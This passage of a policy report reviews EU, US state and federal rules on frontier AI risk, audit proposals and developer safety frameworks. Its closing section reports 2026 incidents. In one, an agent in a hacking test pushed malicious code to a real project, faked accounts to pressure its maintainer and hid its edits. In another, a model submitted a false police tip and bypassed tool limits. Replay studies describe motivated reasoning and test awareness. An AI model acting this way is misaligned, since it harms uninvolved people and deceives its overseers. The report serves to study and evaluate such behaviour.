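Several of the negotiators remained unhappy. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that Benifei, Voss and other members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk assessment.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has enforced

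The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta had already announced it would not sign. The Act still binds companies that haven't signed, but they don't have to follow the Code's procedure for finding risks.

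The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At a press briefing in September, a Commission spokesman responded to a question about the incidents with OpenAI's agents by saying that the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

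So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

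By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Code asks signatories to manage risks during development as well as after release, but it is voluntary.

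In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to a report cited by Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

None of the questions that Virkkunen and the Commission's spokesperson have described is about economic security or how developers decide which risks to leave out. The year's incidents were break-ins, so officials naturally started there. They may get to the open list later. The question about monitoring could lead them to it, because a widespread accounting error would show up in data from real use.

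They will need more people to do it. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build up its capacity to check those declarations. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. When the enforcement powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small, busy with hacking incidents, is unlikely to spend much time asking why a developer left bookkeeping errors off its list of risks.

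## US state laws and bills in Congress that define risk by catastrophe

California and New York have laws on "catastrophic risk", which they define as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois has followed their model. In the EU, by contrast, each developer decides whether a harm is large enough to count as systemic. Three bills in Congress would add a federal regulator, and one of them would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

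### California's definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

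- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes getting property by lying.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it presumably includes money in a bank account as well as buildings. The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software when the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

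The law covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments and the results. These duties don't require developers to test for harms outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

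Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so if an agent escaped its controls and cost a company $2 million, the incident would not qualify on that ground. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

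The state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The definition of "catastrophic risk" isn't one of them, so the annual review could bring in more companies without adding any new kind of harm.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment adopted California's term. It also tied the harm to a single incident, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The numbers and the three kinds of conduct are the same as California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law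 firm Morrison Foerster, also found that the two laws share one definition.

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the Act's regulator, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Staff there would be better placed than most to understand what happens when an agent mishandles payments. They can write rules to implement the Act, but they probably can't add a risk that the legislature left out.

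The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is "modeled substantially" on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also found all three laws very similar in scope and substance. The main difference is that Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Auditors will check whether a large developer complies with the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They will therefore examine how the developer handles catastrophic risk, but will have no duty to look for other harms.

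Illinois will also let developers comply by meeting a federal standard. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that such a standard would have to match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk assessment and audits. A federal standard that covered only economic harm therefore wouldn't qualify.

### Models that developers use themselves

California's law also covers a developer's internal use of its models, which can begin well before release. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses its models before using them extensively in-house, and how it manages the resulting catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. New York similarly requires developers to send summaries, according to IRMI.

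The California summaries cover only catastrophic risk, and the public won't see them because the statute exempts them from the state's public records law. If a developer's own agent turned off the software that monitors it, the developer would have to consider whether this could lead to a catastrophe, but the law would require nothing if the agent kept paying the wrong contractors.

### Two billion dollars in losses and no catastrophe

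In the earlier example, a thousand firms use invoice agents built on one model, and the agents misread some bank details. If the firms are unconnected and each one's agent sends strangers $2 million over a year that is never recovered, the firms lose $2 billion in total. That is twice California's threshold, and the money is almost certainly "property".

The phrase "single incident" is the first obstacle. The statute doesn't define "incident", but 1,000 firms making different payments on different days seem to be at least 1,000 incidents. Counted separately, each firm's loss is 1/500 of the threshold.

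An earlier draft of SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, though the draft's threshold for deaths and injuries was higher, at 100 people. A year of the same mistake could plausibly be a course of conduct, so the draft might have covered it. The final law kept only "single incident", and a court could take that as a sign that lawmakers didn't want to add up separate events.

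A shared fault in the model might still make the losses one incident. If the developer sent out a faulty update one evening and all 1,000 agents had paid the wrong accounts by morning, most people would call that one incident. At $2 million each, losses at 501 firms would pass the threshold. The argument is much weaker if the fault stays in the model for a year and each firm runs into it whenever a certain kind of invoice arrives. The statute refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which suggests counting what the model did rather than the defects behind it. Losses from a fault that took a week to affect all the firms could be counted as one incident or as many.

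Even the overnight failure probably wouldn't qualify, because misreading an account number isn't on the list of conduct. It doesn't involve weapons or hacking. The same mistake by a clerk wouldn't be theft, which requires an intention to take someone else's property. An agent that tried to do what the firm asked and got it wrong also hasn't evaded anyone's control.

The answer changes if the update leads the agents to bypass their payment limits to clear a backlog. They would then arguably be evading their users' control, at a cost of $2 billion in one night. If that risk was foreseeable and material, the developer should have assessed it. Agents that lied to suppliers to get refunds could also meet the definition, because that might be theft by false pretences.

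The list of conduct therefore matters more here than the $1 billion threshold. If California cut the threshold to $1 million, each of the 1,000 losses would be large enough, but the law still wouldn't cover the misread bank details. Job losses fit the law's definition even less well. A thousand firms replacing their bookkeepers with agents isn't an incident, and the wages the bookkeepers would have earned next year are probably not property.

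### The three bills in Congress

The state approach has influenced Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says its requirements on risk frameworks "closely track the state laws". In July they introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would have licensed independent organisations to judge whether the largest developers had adequate plans for reducing catastrophic risk, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

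Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft that week. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compared them as they stood on 4 December:

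| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the regulator can block a model | Approval required for each advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
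| Unintended actions against third parties | No liability rule described | No liability rule described | Developers are liable |

Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to assess economic harm in any of the three. The sponsors' statements are mostly about danger. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promised oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs listed threats to public safety, critical infrastructure, national security and "the systems we all depend on". The last phrase could include the payment system, but it comes from a press statement, not a legal definition. She also said the draft's emergency power was for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which wouldn't describe a year of scattered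 accounting losses.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft comes closest to covering everyday harm from agents. A supplier that goes unpaid because a customer's agent sent the money elsewhere seems to be a third party, and the agent's action was unintended. The customer that lost the $2 million may not be a third party, because it was using the agent. The rule's coverage depends largely on how the final text defines "third party" and whether it sets a minimum loss.

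If the rule did cover ordinary losses, developers would have a reason to test for payment errors even without a regulator asking. This incentive works only when someone notices the loss, traces it to the model and thinks it is worth suing over. A supplier missing $2 million would probably sue, but a customer overcharged by $20 wouldn't. Most of the draft's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

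Trahan has put liability in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Bills on labour market data are also separate.

### Arguments for and against a high threshold

A threshold such as $1 billion in damage gives developers something more definite to plan around than "economic security", one of the EU Code's examples. But it adds less clarity than it seems to, because lawyers can argue about "single incident", "materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight", and nobody can calculate before release what a new model's failures will cost.

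Supporters also want to keep the burden light. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised that bill for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates" and sparing smaller innovators red tape. This is a good argument for limiting the rules to a few large developers, but a weaker one for limiting the risks those developers assess, because testing for payment errors at a company with $500 million in revenue costs a start-up nothing.

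The best argument for the threshold is that some harms can't be remedied. A firm that loses $2 million can claim on its insurance, sue its software supplier or stop using the agent, but nobody can compensate the people a biological weapon has killed. A developer with a few weeks for testing before a release should probably spend most of them on the risk of such a weapon. Concentrated losses can also be worse than scattered ones of the same size. If a bank loses $2 billion overnight, it may fail and cause other firms to fail, whereas 1,000 healthy firms might each absorb a $2 million loss.

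But firms can protect themselves only against losses they know about. One firm may treat its $2 million loss as bad luck, without learning that 999 others had the same problem. The developer might see the pattern in its customers' complaints, but under the California definition it has no duty to tell anyone. The legislature found that incident reports "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI, but it required them only for bodily harm, catastrophes and a narrow kind of deception.

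The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given officials earlier warning. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, it had four triggers for an incident report, three of which required no harm, and developers would have had 72 hours to report. The commentary criticised the bill because the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". Reporting alone would still be an improvement for dispersed losses, provided the triggers covered ordinary errors as well as dangerous behaviour.

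California could restore "course of conduct" to its definition, but that would solve only the counting problem. Lawmakers would also have to add ordinary errors to the list of conduct, and developers would then have to estimate losses across thousands of businesses whose accounts they can't see. A simpler rule would require developers to report any fault that cost, say, 20 or more customers money, without having to prove the total loss. Even this would depend on customers telling the developer what they had lost, and California's reporting duties apply only to developers.

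## A proposal for outside audits that leaves out economic change

An invoice agent that misreads bank details falls outside California's law, but an outside auditor could still look for the fault. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that would cover errors that harm a user's property, with no $1 billion threshold. The audits wouldn't cover the loss of jobs and skills when such agents work well. The proposal separates these harms by how directly a company's conduct led to them, but judging directness depends on more than cause and effect.

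### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues want audits to focus on risks where a company's "action or inaction can be directly linked to harmful outcomes". They list at least four categories:

- Intentional misuse, as when someone uses a model for fraud, a cyber attack, a weapon or large-scale disinformation.
- Unintended system behaviour, which ranges from unreliable work to loss of control.
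- Information security, which includes theft of the model or of customers' data, and sabotage of the model.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harm from people's interaction with AI that is neither clearly misuse nor clearly a malfunction, such as emotional dependence.

The word "inaction" makes the rule fairly broad. A developer that never tested how its model reads bank details has arguably done nothing, but an auditor could still link the lost money to the missing test.

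The proposal is less clear about how small an error can be and still count. Its summary mentions errors that harm users, their property or third parties, while the fuller definition emphasises accidents with large consequences. One wrong payment probably wouldn't count, but a fault in a model that a thousand firms use probably would, because the proposal doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

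In each category, the auditor would compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. This works well only where good standards exist. For example, there is no agreed limit on how often an agent may pay the wrong supplier. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria, so an auditor could choose an acceptable error rate, but the developer could easily dispute it.

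### Why the audit covers the whole company

Suppose an auditor tests a developer's main chatbot and finds that it reads bank details correctly. The auditor may be right and still learn little about the risk, because the developer might also have built an accounting company a version that can make payments. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company's work as if it represented the whole.

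An audit can miss risks even if it examines the right product. The developer may later give the agent a new tool or relax a filter, so that the auditor's results no longer apply. Combining safe parts can also create a danger, such as when a model that drafts payment instructions feeds a program that carries them out. And a company can protect its public product well while leaving the model itself exposed to thieves, who could run it without any safeguards.

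The proposal therefore has auditors examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and systems. Governance may be the most useful of these to examine for everyday harm. An auditor could ask who reads customers' complaints about wrong payments, and whether that person can delay an update.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels by depth. At the lowest, the auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system, with limited information from inside the company. At the second, the audit takes months and includes records of earlier incidents and interviews with product and policy staff. An auditor would probably find a pattern in customers' complaints only at this second level, which Brundage and colleagues set as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels, which are meant to catch deliberate deception, weren't yet feasible.

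Embedded evaluators might find the same pattern sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with outside evaluators under a plan to give them access similar to an employee's.

All these checks take place at the developer. The proposal excludes firms that only install someone else's model, because developers control a model's basic behaviour and can improve many products by fixing one fault. Brundage and colleagues expect separate checks in particular industries and workplaces to cover the rest. That division is sensible for the misread bank details, but it leaves out much of organisational risk, since no auditor under this plan visits the firm whose clerks have stopped checking the agent's payments.

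### What 300 incidents can show

Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI and those that didn't cause very significant harm. The first group included incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, which are highly capable but only at driving. The second included a machine learning book with invented citations.

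This is decent evidence that the list doesn't miss a common type of reported accident. It is much weaker evidence about slow harm, because someone has to notice an event, connect it with AI and report it before it enters a database. An agent that deletes a company's data causes an event with a date and a victim. There is no such event when a clerk gets slightly worse at spotting errors every month, or when a firm decides not to hire a junior bookkeeper and the person who would have got the job never finds out.

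The database can include dispersed harm, but only as separate reports. If a thousand firms lose money to the same fault, three of them might report it in ways that look unrelated, and leaving out minor harms can remove even those reports. Invented citations do little damage in one book but could do a lot across thousands of books and business reports, and someone who judged each entry separately wouldn't see the total harm.

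An incident database also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't record how many tasks AI completed without trouble. These 300 entries date from before the proposal appeared in January, so they predate many of the agents now used in offices.

To detect slow harm, researchers would need other data, such as repeated tests of the same clerks, random samples of old payments, or payroll records. Brundage and colleagues don't use the database's 300 entries to justify leaving out structural risks, and nobody else should, because the database would miss most structural harm even if it were happening.

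### How the categories compare with laws and company policies

Brundage and colleagues also compared their categories with the policies of developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and with the rules in California, New York and the EU:

| Risk category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered in full |
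| Unintended system behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered in full |
| Information security | Covered in full | Covered in full | Covered in full |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

Information security is the only area covered in full in all three columns, and developers already have commercial reasons to care about it. The EU Code looks the broadest, but its full rating for unintended behaviour is generous. The Code could cover a widespread bookkeeping error, but a developer can still decide that the error isn't systemic and do no further work on it. The comparison has no row for economic change because the proposal leaves it out.

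### Structural risks and the direct-link rule

The proposal gives three examples of the structural risks it excludes. People and societies may gradually lose skills as they hand analytical work to AI, AI may transform the economy, and heavy reliance on AI may make power cuts more damaging. Brundage and colleagues aren't opposed to auditing such risks, and they think requiring companies to publish information about them could be useful. They expect the scope of audits to change, and note that someone could accept the rest of their plan while preferring a different scope.

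There is a good practical argument for excluding economic change. As under the EU Code, no standard sets how many jobs a developer may eliminate, and a developer that failed an audit because of unemployment would have no obvious way to pass the next one.

The rule about direct links explains the exclusion less well. When someone misuses a model to commit fraud, the criminal's choice matters more than anything the developer did. The proposal still includes the harm, presumably because the developer could have blocked the request. A human decision between the developer and the victim is therefore not enough to exclude a harm under this rule, so an employer's decision to dismiss staff can't be enough to exclude job losses.

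Including emotional dependence raises a similar problem. Dependence on a chatbot and the loss of a skill can both develop slowly, and both vary with the person and how they use the product. A record of conversations may connect a person's dependence to particular things the chatbot wrote, though, while a clerk's declining judgement leaves no such record. But the developer of an office agent also makes design choices. If the agent's approval screen lists forty payments above a single "approve all" button, many clerks will probably stop reading the list.

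### Price, autonomy settings and marketing

Pricing is the hardest of a developer's choices to treat as a direct cause. If a developer halves the price of an accounting agent, some employers will replace clerks they would otherwise have kept. But the employers decide whether to replace them, rivals may also cut their prices, and customers benefit from paying less. An auditor could hardly recommend a higher price. If the developer were selling below cost to drive out competitors, a competition authority would be better placed to act.

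The case is much stronger for autonomy settings, at least when the harm is an error. Suppose an agent can by default pay any invoice under $10,000 without asking, and most firms never change the setting. A tester can run the same invoices with limits of $10,000 and $500 and compare the losses, which would show fairly directly how much the developer's default matters.

The same setting could affect skills, because a clerk who reviews more payments gets more practice. Measuring that would take months, and each firm could have changed the limit itself, so the developer's share of the responsibility is harder to establish. The link to jobs is weaker still. A lower limit might keep a few clerks employed to approve payments, but that is a poor reason to recommend lowering it if the checks don't prevent mistakes.

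Marketing is the hardest case. Suppose a developer advertises that its agent can replace an accounts department unsupervised, but its own tests show that it gets one invoice in fifty wrong. The claim is misleading in a way that affects safety, and auditors under this proposal would already check safety claims. A firm that dismissed its clerks because of the advertisement could reasonably blame the developer for the resulting losses.

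If the advertisement is accurate, the clerks still lose their jobs. The advertisement leads to the dismissals just as directly, and the developer intended them. But the developer hasn't obviously done anything wrong. Companies have long sold machines that do people's work, and few people would want an auditor to forbid it.

The real reason to exclude these job losses is therefore that society hasn't made developers responsible for them. That is a political judgement, and auditors are probably right to leave it to legislators. Saying so would be clearer than calling the cause indirect, which suggests that nobody could trace the harm.

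Auditors could still help without a standard for judging whether the job losses are acceptable. Developers can often see what kinds of task customers give their agents, and sometimes how often a person overrules an agent. If developers had to publish such figures, an auditor could check them, as a financial auditor checks a company's sales without deciding whether the company should have made them. Labour economists would then have better data.

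### Which risks developers' own frameworks cover

Auditors would judge companies partly against the companies' own policies, so a gap in those policies could become a gap in the audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In December 2025, the scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

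Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They concentrated on categories they had chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyber attacks. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could have been searching for new risks without getting credit, although outsiders would have had no commitment to hold it to.

Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December, with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

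| Does the framework have a threshold for this risk? | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI that undermines human control | Yes | Yes | No, but a separate legal framework covers loss of control |
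| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes, but exploratory | No, but the same legal framework covers it |
| Everyday errors in office work | No | No | No |
| Lost jobs or skills | No | No | No |

OpenAI (2026) published the last column's legal framework in May to show how it complies with California's law and the EU Code. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks.

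Google has the simplest rule for release. When a model reaches one of the thresholds, an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases it widely. A model that reaches none of them is automatically "deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", even if it makes many mistakes in routine work such as handling invoices. Google leaves other risks to its wider responsibility practices. It also promises to keep looking for new areas of severe risk and to update its approach "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues criticise that phrase because it makes commitments hard to check.

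The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that a "High" result for biology or chemistry requires OpenAI to tighten security and, for a release outside the company, to have safeguards against misuse. In September, OpenAI rated a model "Critical", the next level up, for the first time, because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that this required stronger safeguards.

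OpenAI has also begun to make decisions about alignment before a model is ready for release. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It planned to extend the Preparedness Framework to reflect this. When it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September, it was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before training continues.

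Anthropic leaves more to judgement. Its policy recommends safeguards for the whole industry at each threshold, but the company doesn't promise to follow all of them on its own. The chief executive and a designated safety officer review the risks and decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also approve. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the risk reports the policy introduced, but noted that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

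These categories, or similar concerns, have affected recent decisions. Google at first kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public because of safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

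The Anthropic and Google frameworks address structural risk mainly through automated AI research. Anthropic worries that very fast research could disrupt the global balance of power, and Google mentions structural risks as one route from such research to severe harm. Neither company sets a threshold for AI replacing office staff. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with concerns other than catastrophic risk. It also says it can pause development for reasons outside its framework. Worries about jobs could therefore delay a model, but the framework does not require Anthropic to consider them.

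The argument that holding back achieves little while rivals go ahead applies to more than job losses. Anthropic also gives it as its reason for not promising to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone. Yet Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution to that risk small. Competition may be a reason for a developer to keep selling an office agent, but the developer can still measure and report the agent's effects.

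## Agents that acted beyond their instructions in 2026

Developers' frameworks mostly cover what people could do with a dangerous model. But in 2026, several AI agents did harmful things nobody had asked them to do, and the organisations running them published the details. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, another sent the police a false tip about a murder, and a group of agents hacked a company that hosts AI models. A test of hacking skill would have predicted only some of this behaviour.

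### The British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as capability testers often do.

In ten of the exercise's 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. One of those runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

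In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But it thought several cases had come close to causing harm, because only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

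Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute says it did so because it kept looking for ways to finish a very hard task. In some runs, a setup mistake made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, which probably encouraged the agent to do so. However, it also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### Replaying the attack with more information

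During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it might simply have misunderstood the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet connection.

On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue.

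Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers gave it the same edited summaries and asked directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope, its answers improved as the evidence grew. With about four additions, it began to answer yes more often than not.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. That is still worrying, and operators can't prohibit every harmful action an agent might take.

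Anthropic got a similar result when it replayed one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, although the model stopped once the evidence was unambiguous.

The model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think a drive to complete tasks causes it, though they admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

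Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a reviewer who relied on asking Mythos 5 how it would behave could have been much too confident.

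### Results for newer models

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, to test whether a model would attack an uninvolved outsider to reach it. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
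|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
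| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

In these exercises, Mythos 5 attempted the attack 200 times as often as its successor, Mythos 5.1. The newer model is unlikely to be much worse at hacking, so a capability test would probably rate the two as similarly dangerous. This is the best evidence in the three incidents for adding propensity evaluations to a review.

Capability still affects how often models attack. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be out of scope or harmful, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might attack quite often. The researchers think this could partly explain why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra.

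The low rates for the newer Anthropic models may also be misleading. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of its runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment. The newer Anthropic models did so far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But test awareness could still explain the low attack rates. Järviniemi and colleagues think nobody can yet separate the two explanations, which seems right.

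The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. When Anthropic built its own version of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two newer models had rates of 1% or less in the British exercises. If a regulator blocked every model with a rate above 5%, the same model could pass or fail depending on who wrote the test.

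These problems make a propensity score a poor basis for an automatic rule, but the score can still inform a decision. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The model wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. A developer could reasonably respond to such a result by limiting the model's internet access until further tests settled the question.

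### A small model and a false tip to the police

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes four kinds of unintended action: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a fee or an access restriction, and bypassing limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

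Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby at the time, although the page contained no description.

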